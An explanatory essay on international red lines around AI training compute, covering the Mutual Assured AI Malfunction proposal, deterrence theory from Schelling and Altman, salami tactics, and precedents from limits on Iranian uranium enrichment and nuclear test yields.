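# Red lines around AI training and computing

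## Deterrence and the proposal to apply it to AI projects

A red line around AI training is a limit that one state sets on another state's AI development, backed by a threat to sabotage or attack any project that crosses it. The idea reached a wide audience in March 2025, when three Americans proposed a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Unlike nuclear weapons, which belonged to governments and could be counted, AI is developed mostly inside private companies, on computers that also do ordinary business, and it advances gradually, so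 a state that wants to forbid part of its development has to work out which part.

### How a deterrent threat works

Deterrence means persuading another state, the target state, not to do something by making it expect to be worse off if it does. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this. A state deters by denial when it threatens to make the act fail, for instance with air defences that would bring down most of an attacking bomber force. It deters by punishment when it threatens further harm in response, as when a country that cannot stop an invasion threatens to destroy the invader's cities.

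A red line specifies when a deterrent threat applies. In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that the United States would regard moving or using large quantities of chemical weapons as a red line in the Syrian civil war. This implied both a threat that the United States might respond with force and an assurance that it would not intervene on those grounds while the weapons stayed where they were. The assurance matters because a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

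A little algebra shows how the two halves depend on each other. Let G be what the target state expects to gain by crossing the line and C the cost of the penalty. Let p be the chance that the penalty falls if it crosses, and q the chance that the penalty falls even if it does not. Crossing is then worth G − pC and holding back is worth −qC, so the target state holds back only if

(p − q) × C > G.

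Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 40 and a violation brings the penalty half the time. With a firm assurance (q = 0), the left side is 20 and the threat works. If the deterring state punishes innocent conduct 30% of the time, the left side drops to 8 and the threat fails, although the chance of punishment for a violation has not changed. The inequality is useful for judging proposed thresholds, even though governments do not calculate this way and nobody could fill in the numbers. If neither side can locate a line, or the deterring state cannot check it from abroad, more violations go unpunished (p falls) and more permitted projects are attacked by mistake (q rises).

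### Training runs, chips and clusters

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. Chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. To a first approximation,

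training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a reference, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Running at 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 50,000 reach the same total in 180 days. Because newer chips are faster, analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

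The word "compute" on its own usually means hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses it for the specialised chips in large data centres that supply the power to train, improve and run advanced models (CNAS, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls access to such chips the most important ingredient of AI development, but it does so while defending its support for American export controls on chips. Still, the belief that hardware determines how fast AI advances makes hardware an attractive place to draw a red line.

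Chips need fast connections to work on one model because each has to pass its results to the others many times a minute or more often. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected well enough to share one task. A data centre is the building, with its power supply and cooling, and may hold one or more clusters.

After the first large training run, developers train the model further in a stage called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Developers can repeat post-training many times on the same starting model. The same chips can also run the released model for customers, so a data centre may switch between training and serving customers with no change visible to a satellite.

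### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. If the rival keeps control of such a system, it may gain weapons and economic power that nobody else can match. If it loses control, the disaster will spread beyond its borders. Both outcomes are bad for the lagging state, and its best chance to prevent them is before the system exists. They think the danger is greatest during intelligence recursion, when AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous AI research.

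From this they conclude that an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI will provoke preventive sabotage. The commentary *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the argument that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI or wait for a rival to use a superintelligence against them. Each side knows this about the other, so neither tries for dominance. Deterrence is one of three parts of a wider strategy. The other two are keeping AI away from rogue actors and using it to strengthen one's own economy and military.

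The means of sabotage form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival's laboratories are building and how far they have got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model parameters or chip production, and the developer ends up with a poor model and perhaps no idea why. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.
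3. Overt cyberattack, for example on the power plants or cooling systems that a data centre relies on. The victim notices at once.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which the three men expect to be unnecessary in most cases.

Above these rungs lie threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI, and the ordinary escalation ladders of great-power conflict.

The three proposers say that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation, because sabotaging a destabilising project is relatively easy. The claim about ease has some support. A large data centre is a fixed target that uses an enormous amount of electricity, and states have begun to attack them. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* cites as proof that such attacks work. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States.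 Its strikes are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but little evidence of whether a peacetime threat to attack one would change what a government or a company builds.

MAIM also differs in kind from mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence in the Cold War rested on punishment, while MAIM, at least on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder, rests on denial: the saboteur ruins the project and leaves the rest of the country alone. Denial has a weakness as a deterrent because the target state can lose only what it has put into the project. Suppose success would bring that state a net gain of 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage works four times in five. The expected value of trying is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so the state is better off trying. With those figures, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91% of the time before the attempt stops being worthwhile. Otherwise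 the deterring state has to escalate to punishment. Repeated sabotage might still frustrate a determined rival, but that would be attrition, and the deterring state would have to carry out its threat again and again.

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent the use of weapons, and a missile launch has a definite beginning, whereas MAIM is meant to keep a project from reaching a certain stage of construction. Sabotage has to come early enough to matter, while the project still looks much like a technology company's legitimate work.

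### Who has taken the idea up, and who disputes it

The most discussed plan since then for acting on such a threat came out in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Jacob Stokes, an Obama-era national security official who is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program, wrote the report about what the United States and China might do as artificial general intelligence approaches. He defines AGI as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Most discussion of MAIM imagines an American lead and a Chinese saboteur, but Stokes also considers a surprise Chinese breakthrough that leaves the United States as the "laggard state".

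Stokes's options escalate in a similar way. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that the laggard could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous. He also discusses stealing or reverse engineering the technology.

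Stokes's recommendation on force is a scenario exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene. At an online event a week after publication, he added that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. If American planning has got no further than that, the claim that MAIM already holds looks premature for the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. Press accounts exaggerated his position. TechRadar's headline had him calling for bombs, and both TechRadar and Wilkins describe him as treating AGI as inevitable. Stokes makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will arrive, and only assumes for his analysis that it is imminent or already here.

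It is also doubtful whether this amounts to deterrence, because a plan that Washington keeps secret cannot discourage a Chinese project, even if it might stop one. Stokes does recommend diplomatic channels with China that put AGI on the agenda, and he notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Washington would need something like that to communicate a red line.

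*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a hostile reply in China's state-run Global Times, calls even talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and points out that both countries have nuclear weapons. Much of the piece is invective, but it makes one argument that deserves an answer, which is that the global digital order will collapse if any country may label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The writers are objecting to the missing assurance, because they see no amount of restraint that would make Chinese computing safe from attack. William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, raised the same problem when he called it reckless to strike data centres over how somebody "might or might not" use them later.

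Other critics dispute the premise that a rival's success would be intolerable. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for restraint because American nuclear forces keep the country secure whatever China achieves in AI, and because it expects several centres of power to persist. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND research institute and the University of Pennsylvania, that states will remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even after AGI. Stokes holds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost. If these writers are right, sabotage is not worth the risk of war, and a threat of it is hard to believe. But governments act on what they expect, and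 one that feared disempowerment might act even if Fearon had the better argument.

A January 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues the opposite. In a winner-takes-all contest, the threat of destruction no longer deters states that regard losing their sovereignty as worse than war. In the terms used above, G becomes so large that no penalty outweighs it. But the same fear would make the deterring state readier to strike and so raise p, which weakens the argument. The argument better supports a gloomier conclusion, that both sides run great risks and the outcome depends on who misjudges the other. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, also writing for RAND, argues that the danger of miscalculation lies in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody can be sure how close a rival is.

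The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses that uncertainty. Its central objection is that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proposers admit. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose avoiding this difficulty by having the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that conflict over AI loses its appeal. This too is a form of denial, aimed at would-be saboteurs, but it directly conflicts with MAIM, which works only while data centres remain easy to sabotage.

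Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states pursue it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The choice of whether to intervene falls mainly in the second phase. Yet he concedes that the phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable", and he asks for better ways to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang face the same difficulty in identifying an "aggressive bid" for dominance. A company can move towards one by buying more chips, running them longer or training an existing model further, but it would also do each of these to serve its customers better. Because commercial computing grows along a continuous scale, it is unclear at what point a threat of sabotage could begin.

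## Why thresholds must stand out, and how small steps defeat them

A state that draws a red line through a rising quantity such as computing power has to choose one point on the scale, and the state it wants to deter has to see why that point matters more than the ones beside it. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling explained why only a few points can serve this purpose. His theory also helps explain how states commonly get around threats by advancing in steps too small to be worth punishing.

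### Focal points

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) begins with people who want to cooperate but cannot talk. Schelling asked an informal sample to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York on a certain day, with no agreed place or hour. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody chose noon. When he told people to split $100 into two piles to match an unseen partner's split, 36 out of 41 made two piles of $50. People chose noon and the even split because they expected others to notice them too, not because either was a better answer in itself. A focal point is a solution that parties settle on because it stands out to all of them, even without an agreement.

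A focal point usually has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. Which point stands out also depends on who is playing. Schelling suspected that Grand Central did well because he had put the question to people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York end there, and Washington and Beijing have less in common than those people did.

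Rivals can use focal points too. In another of his puzzles, two commanders each want as much ground as possible but wish to avoid a battle, and each must send troops to a line without consulting the other. On each side, 14 of a little over 20 players drew the line along the river. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines. A commander who wanted a line beyond the river could not tell his opponent which one he meant, so it made sense to accept the river even if it gave him the worse half of the map. The samples were small and the stakes imaginary, so the results show that such coordination is possible, but not how often governments manage it.

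Schelling thought the same pull operates when the parties can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold firm there by asking, "If not here, where?" If he falls back to 49%, he no longer has that defense, and the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

Schelling concluded that rivals in a limited war can share a tacit limit only if it differs in kind from the alternatives. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept poison gas off the battlefield, largely without a formal agreement. They might have settled on gas against soldiers only, or gas only in defence, and some such rule might have been fairer to one side. But enemies who could not confer had no way to agree on how much gas to allow, where and in what circumstances, and a rule of no gas avoided those questions. For the same reason, the United States could make its restraint in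 Indochina clear by giving the French equipment but no troops. It could probably have added aircraft and kept the limit clear, but it could not have sent some ground forces and persuaded anyone that no more would follow.

Nuclear weapons were a harder case. By the late 1950s the United States had warheads small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists called them just another form of artillery. Schelling accepted the physical similarity but thought that a limit depends on what each side expects the other to respect. He proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write a rule restricting nuclear weapons by size, target, rate of use or anything else they like, and win a prize if all the rules match. He predicted that only simple rules, such as no use at all, would get many matches. Technical progress made intermediate rules harder to hold, because once warheads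 come in every size, no particular size is an obvious place to stop. "Legalistic limits have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous," he wrote. "No nuclear weapons" meets that standard, unlike "not too many." A total ban on AI chips would meet it too, but is of little use as a red line because no government would give them up altogether.

A limit's authority depends on expectations, so governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling thought that a ban on nuclear tests, or even long discussion of one, would set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons, and that routine use of nuclear explosives for moving earth would blur the distinction. A single use in war might end the tradition of non-use, because nobody could rely on it in the next war. Nuclear weapons had gone unused in war for about fifteen years when he wrote, whereas a threshold for AI would start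 with no such history.

A country that gives up a conspicuous boundary can therefore lose credibility as well as the territory behind it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting for Texas. By yielding California, he argues, the Americans would virtually have told the Soviets that they could have Texas, and nobody would believe an American promise to make a stand at the Mississippi.

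A conspicuous boundary can also fail if nobody sees the threat behind it. The 38th parallel had divided the two Koreas, and American-led forces crossed it northward in October 1950. China then secretly moved armies into North Korea and attacked by surprise, which brought it major tactical gains but no chance of deterrence. Schelling thought that if China had entered early and conspicuously, the American-led side might have been content with what it had won and unwilling to fight a second war for the rest of the North.

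### Salami tactics

A state facing a clear threat can use salami tactics, dividing the forbidden act into steps that are each too small to be worth punishing. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on territorial expansion, treats these steps as faits accomplis, gains that a state takes without asking, leaving the other side to accept them or escalate. Its examples include China's assertions of maritime control in the South China Sea, Russia's seizures of territory in Georgia and Ukraine, and Israel's expanding settlements in the West Bank.

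Schelling credited children with inventing the tactic of advancing by small steps. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted on the website Athenarium, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give a Cold War version. The Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany. It brings tank brigades to Berlin for training, provokes incidents along the edge of West Berlin, and sends a division to keep order. Then it closes the corridor to West Berlin, and the East Germans offer to supply the starving city. After each move the Americans ask whether this is an invasion, and each time there is a respectable argument that it is not.

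A hypothetical example shows why small steps work. Suppose the completed act would do 100 units of harm to the deterring state, and enforcement, meaning whatever it takes to stop the current step and all later ones, would do 20. If the target state did everything at once, enforcement would be worthwhile. But if it takes ten equal steps, each does only 10 units of harm. No single step justifies enforcement, so a state that considers each step by itself ends up suffering 100 units of harm to avoid 20.

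The way out is to treat a step as evidence about the rest. Let r be the chance that a target state which takes one step unopposed will go on to take all the others. Letting the first step pass then costs

10 + 90r

on average, which exceeds 20 once r is above one in nine, or about 11%. The deterring state does not need to be at all sure of its rival's plans. By the eighth step, however, only two more remain, the average cost is 10 + 20r, and r has to exceed 50%. At the ninth step no value of r is high enough. The deterring state learns more about its rival's intentions with every step, but it has less and less left to protect.

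Waiting can still be sensible. If r is 30%, enforcing at once has an expected loss of 20. Letting one step pass, and enforcing only if a second follows, has an expected loss of 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16. Never enforcing has an expected loss of 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37. Tolerating one step therefore has the lowest expected loss, provided that the deterring state will act on the next. But officials' good reasons for excusing the first step may also apply to the second.

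AI may follow a different pattern, in which one step does a rival all the harm and the others do none. Suppose the whole loss of 100 comes at a single step, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the deterring state will know when it has happened. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the loss. If it does not, the second has a 1 in 9 chance, and the chance keeps rising with each harmless step.

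| Step | Chance that this step brings the loss, if none has yet | Expected loss from this step | Chance, seen from the start, that an earlier step has brought the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| 4 | 14% | 14 | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| 7 | 25% | 25 | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 90% |

A state that judges each step alone is indifferent between enforcing and waiting at step six and first prefers to enforce at step seven, when there is a 60% chance that the loss has already occurred. If the target state means to take all ten steps, this policy leads to an average loss of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, compared with 20 for stopping it at the outset. If the deterring state could not tell whether the loss had happened, it would do even worse, because the chance at each step would stay at 10% and it would never act.

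Both calculations assume that enforcement costs the same at every step. For AI, that probably understates the drawbacks of delay, since the target state's growing capabilities might help it defend its data centres. The calculations also ignore each step's economic benefits to that state, which give it innocent reasons to keep going.

A focal point changes what a step reveals about the rival, but not the damage the step does. Suppose that the fourth of the ten equal steps crosses a boundary that both sides recognise. Before that step, the deterring state puts r at 5%. Crossing the boundary shows that the rival will risk a penalty, so the deterring state raises its estimate to 60%. The expected loss from letting the step pass rises from 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 to 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46, which makes enforcement at 20 worthwhile. The rival can work this out too, so it has a reason to stop after the third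 step. If the fourth step had looked just like the third, the estimate would have stayed at 5% and neither side would have expected enforcement.

The boundary also has to be in a useful place. In the version where the loss comes all at once, a focal point at the fourth step leaves a 30% chance that a permitted step causes the disaster. Conspicuous boundaries are accidents of geography, history or technology, so the dangerous step may come before them.

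A deterring state can sometimes create a boundary where no natural one exists. American troops in Western Europe were too few to win a land war against the Red Army, but the Soviets could not have advanced without attacking them. Slantchev describes the troops both as a tripwire, because their deaths would have forced the United States to fight, and as plate glass, because only a large and unmistakable assault could break through. The Soviets therefore could not have occupied the territory through a series of small moves. A state can hardly station troops in a rival's data centres, so a threat against AI projects cannot use this method unless the rival agrees to inspectors.

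Schelling suggested dividing the penalty into small steps too. If a recipient of foreign aid misuses a little money, the donor can withhold a little aid. That threat is much easier to believe than a threat to end all aid, and the first few cuts teach the recipient to expect more. In the example of ten equal steps, a penalty that harmed the deterring state by only 2 would be worth imposing to prevent a step that harmed it by 10. The deterring state can also punish preparations that do no harm in themselves. To protect a dog from a man who would kick it, Schelling proposed a modest punishment for each step the man takes towards the dog.

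Small penalties need a visible baseline. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The announcement was not very convincing, because the agency had not set the basic amounts and nobody could have checked whether a country's aid had been raised or cut. Covert sabotage has a similar defect, because the developer may never learn that it was being punished.

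Graduated force has a worse record than graduated aid. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, traces the American bombing of North Vietnam partly to Schelling's ideas, by way of John McNaughton, Schelling's friend and protégé at the Pentagon. The bombing was meant to send signals and change incentives, but North Vietnam kept supporting the insurgency in the South. Gavin also quotes Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, on Schelling's plan for demonstrative nuclear strikes. Nitze thought that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and then the first would use twelve, until somebody decided that a full first strike made more sense. Sabotaging a data centre is more severe than docking an aid payment and less severe than bombing a country, so neither precedent is a reliable guide to how a rival would react.

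### Four weaknesses of a red line

The political scientist Daniel Altman developed these ideas into a theory of why red lines fail. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes an international crisis as a contest in which the challenger looks for gaps in its opponent's red lines and takes as much as it can without firing on the other side, while the opponent tries to close the gaps. Scholars usually treat a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) compares the challenger to an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal could shoot the man, threaten to shoot him unless he hands over the wallet, or grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back.

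Altman assembled data on land seizures since 1918 and found that states gained territory this way far more often than by coercing another state into ceding it. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, by which he means an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. Only one of 36 island seizures led to war, over the Falklands in 1982. The two-thirds figure would be stronger evidence that ambiguity invites seizure if it came with a count of the grey areas that nobody seized, because disputed places also attract trouble for other reasons. At least for land, states more often seize a grey area once than take territory slice by slice. The same data contain only a few runs of repeated gains by one state against another, including Germany's in the 1930s and those in the Spratly Islands.

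According to Altman, red lines leave openings when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. A line can have several of these four weaknesses at once.

Nothing sets an arbitrary line apart from the positions just beyond it, so it is vulnerable to salami tactics, in which a rival advances by small steps. China has expanded this way in the South China Sea, through patrols, construction on reefs, and runways. A neighbour that did not resist the last step has no special reason to fight over the next. Limits on uranium enrichment have the same problem, since 21% is hardly different from 20%.

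An imprecise line leaves doubt about which acts it covers. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials negotiating the sale of fighter aircraft asked in November 1968 what the word meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that an untested and unannounced device would not count. On that reading, Israel could build a bomb and claim to have kept its word. The American commitment to Berlin was also vague. Nobody had established whether it obliged the United States to prevent a wall through the city, and when the wall went up in 1961, Washington had to argue that it had lost nothing that was rightfully its own. Schelling thought the United States still lost something, even though it had broken no explicit promise. Governments sometimes leave a line vague on purpose, hoping that a rival will keep well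 back from it.

An incomplete red line blocks some routes to the outcome it forbids and leaves others open. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. A convoy would have had to force its way past Soviet troops, so the Western powers supplied the city by air. The Soviets then had to choose between shooting down transport planes and letting the blockade fail. They lifted it after eleven months.

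An unverifiable line forbids something that the deterring state cannot reliably see. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly against Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba while Soviet ships were secretly delivering them. The Soviet Union planned to have the missiles in place before the United States found out. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, in time for Kennedy to demand the missiles' removal. If the photographs had come a month or two later, he would have faced working missiles.

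Fixing one of these weaknesses can create another. Schelling observed that a precise threat has to be tied to visible acts, which may mean punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them, and that it may need some arbitrary element. A ban on "dangerously powerful AI" targets what the deterring state cares about, but it is imprecise and hard to verify from outside. A ban on training runs above a stated number of operations is precise, but the number is arbitrary because nothing in particular changes at that point.

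An arbitrary number can still become prominent if it is the only one anybody has proposed. Schelling tried a game in which two players win prizes if they pick the same letter out of five, and each letter is worth a different amount to each player. One player suggested R before the referee forbade further talk. Eight of the nine people who received the suggestion chose R, although they had other favourites. Competing information weakened such signals. Schelling told pairs of players that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and asked them to share a tax bill of $25 without consulting each other. Most divided it in proportion to income, but when he added details of family size and spending habits, most split it evenly instead. A single limit on computing announced by one government might catch on by default, but it would have less chance among a dozen rival proposals.

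### Provocation and assurance

Altman has since argued, with the political scientist Kathleen Powers, that even a well-designed red line has costs. It can provoke the target state, and it fails without an assurance. This is partly because a government with little interest in doing something may want to do it once a rival has forbidden it, since obeying would look like submission. In the first section's example, an expected penalty of 20 deterred a state that stood to gain 10. If the public warning makes defiance worth another 12, the gain becomes 22 and the same threat fails.

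Steps that make a threat believable can also provoke. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best defence against sudden seizures, but he warns that deploying one can be both a provocation and a fait accompli. His example is the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. He thinks the lack of Japanese troops there is a serious vulnerability, but that sending them would be risky and that the chance to do so shrinks as China grows stronger. A government planning to sabotage a rival's data centres would face a similar problem. It would need access to their power and cooling systems well in advance, and a rival that discovered this access could reasonably see it as the start of an attack.

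The timing of a red line also matters. Slantchev distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which aims to make a state do something or undo what it has done. A state making a deterrent threat can announce its line and wait, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target state can stall until its project is complete. AI developers add computing power all the time, so a limit announced slightly late would require the target state to shut something down. That would be harder to enforce and more humiliating to accept than a limit on machines nobody had built yet.

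Military strength can undermine an assurance. Schelling pointed out that a state that is too capable of a surprise attack may frighten its opponent into striking first. Gavin finds an unresolved tension in Schelling's work. In his writing on arms control, Schelling wanted each superpower to feel secure that the other would not attack, but in his writing on coercion he recommended creating and exploiting uncertainty about what might happen next.

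Enforcing early counters salami tactics but makes it harder to assure a rival that restraint will be respected. In the model of ten equal steps, enforcing against the first step is worthwhile once r exceeds 11%. A state that acted on an estimate of 12% would be attacking a rival that had no intention of going further about seven times out of eight. Such attacks would raise q, the chance that a rival is punished despite its restraint, and so weaken the threat. Slantchev notes the same trade-off in automatic retaliation, where a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event.

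A deterring state could reward restraint, for example with aid for every year without a violation, but Slantchev notes that this means paying continually and may strengthen the rival. A cheaper assurance is to define what the line permits as carefully as what it forbids. For AI, the deterring state would tell the rival which training runs and data centres it can operate without fear of sabotage, and then leave them alone even when they grow.

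## Earlier limits on continuous quantities: enriched uranium and nuclear test yields

Governments have tried before to limit quantities that increase gradually and are hard to observe from abroad. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced a limit on Iran's enriched uranium, backed by a threat of force. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, then argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviets were complying. Both limits were arbitrary in Altman's sense, as a limit on computing would be.

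### The line at the United Nations

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich it by removing other isotopes. Most power stations use fuel at 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. A country that has reached 20% has already done most of the work of reaching 90%, because it has removed most of the other isotopes. Ignoring losses, 1 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 29 kg of uranium at 3.5%, 5 kg at 20%, 1.7 kg at 60% or 1.1 kg at 90%.

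Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly in September 2012 that Iran had to pass through three stages of enrichment, low, medium and high, and that the red line belonged before the end of the second. He put the line on enrichment, which outsiders could measure, because it takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants that Israel could see and strike, whereas Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom (Washington Examiner, *Full Text of Netanyahu's U.N. Address*, 2012).

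He gave no figure in kilograms. Analysts generally took him to mean about 240 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to 20%. That is roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Seven weeks later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012) that Iran had produced 232.8 kg of the gas at 20%, about 7 kg short of the presumed line. But Iran had only 134.9 kg in storage, because it had sent 96.3 kg to a plant that turns the gas into uranium oxide for reactor fuel.

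Netanyahu had not said whether converted material counted, so Iran could be seen as either almost at the line or little more than halfway there. The conversion was also reversible, and the Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* (2012) estimated that turning fuel plates back into gas would take several months.

Iran had made 43.4 kg since the previous report at the end of August. At that pace, and without further conversion, it would have stored 240 kg by about the end of May 2013, much as Netanyahu predicted. In November 2013, the stock was still only about 196 kg (IAEA, 2013). Iran had already been converting the gas before Netanyahu drew the line in his speech. It had fed 71.25 kg into the process by the August 2012 report, according to the news agency IPS, and it said that it wanted the fuel for research reactors. The threat may have encouraged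 Iran to convert more, but these figures are not enough to tell.

Meanwhile the rest of the programme grew. Between the August and November 2012 reports, Iran added 991 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, and 644 at Fordow, a smaller one inside a mountain. Its stock of gas enriched to up to 5% rose from 5,303 kg in November 2012 to 7,154 kg a year later. These additions shortened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, without changing the stock that Netanyahu had singled out. Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time needed for a given amount of enrichment. Netanyahu complained about the new centrifuges to the General Assembly in 2013 and, according to the United Nations summary of his speech, said Iran was positioning itself to race across the red line.

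The American red line was different. President Obama had said that he would not allow Iran to acquire a nuclear weapon, which left open how close to one Iran could get. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016), a study of nuclear limits by a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes part of the difference between the Israeli and American lines to military capability. Israel lacked the American bombs and refuelling aircraft needed to reach deeply buried plants, so it had to act earlier. An Iranian government that wanted to respect a red line would have had to choose which of the two to follow.

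### Caps with inspectors

Iran eliminated its uranium gas enriched to 20% as a result of negotiations. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped installing centrifuges and accepted daily inspections in exchange for limited sanctions relief. A year later, Iran Watch (2014) reported, citing the IAEA, that Iran had enriched nothing above 5% since the agreement took effect and had diluted or converted all of its 20% gas.

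The full agreement of July 2015 between Iran and six powers replaced one line with a set of caps. Iran could run roughly 5,000 older centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium only at Natanz and only to 3.67%, and could keep no more than 300 kg of the product. Inspectors could follow the uranium from the mine to the centrifuge and could ask to visit suspect sites, though Iran could delay a visit for some weeks. If Iran broke the terms, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council agreed to keep them lifted.

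Each cap was arbitrary on its own, but the negotiators chose the combination so that Iran would always need at least a year to make the material for a bomb. The 300 kg cap applied to the gas, which holds about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, that contains roughly 7 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as enough for a state to make a bomb. Lebovic doubts that a year was the right target. The United States did not need that long to move its forces into place, and new sanctions would need longer to work, so asking for a year may have suggested that Washington was unsure it would act.

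President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the caps. By November 2020 its stock was 12 times the limit and it was enriching to 4.5%, according to Iran Watch (2020), but no country attacked it over these breaches. The following year Iran was enriching to 60%, and Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that it could make enough material for a bomb in perhaps a month. They noted that every president since George W. Bush had kept "all options" open, but none had needed to think concretely about what would trigger force, because Iran had always been many months or years away from that point.

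A tacit line seems to have formed anyway, at 90% enrichment. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), a paper from a Washington institute that favours a harder policy on Iran, argues that Iran could accumulate more uranium at 5%, 20% or 60% and provoke only protests, but could hardly start enriching to 90% without risking a military response. Unlike a limit in kilograms, the 90% level marked a change of kind with an obvious connection to weapons, and Iran built up its stockpile below that level.

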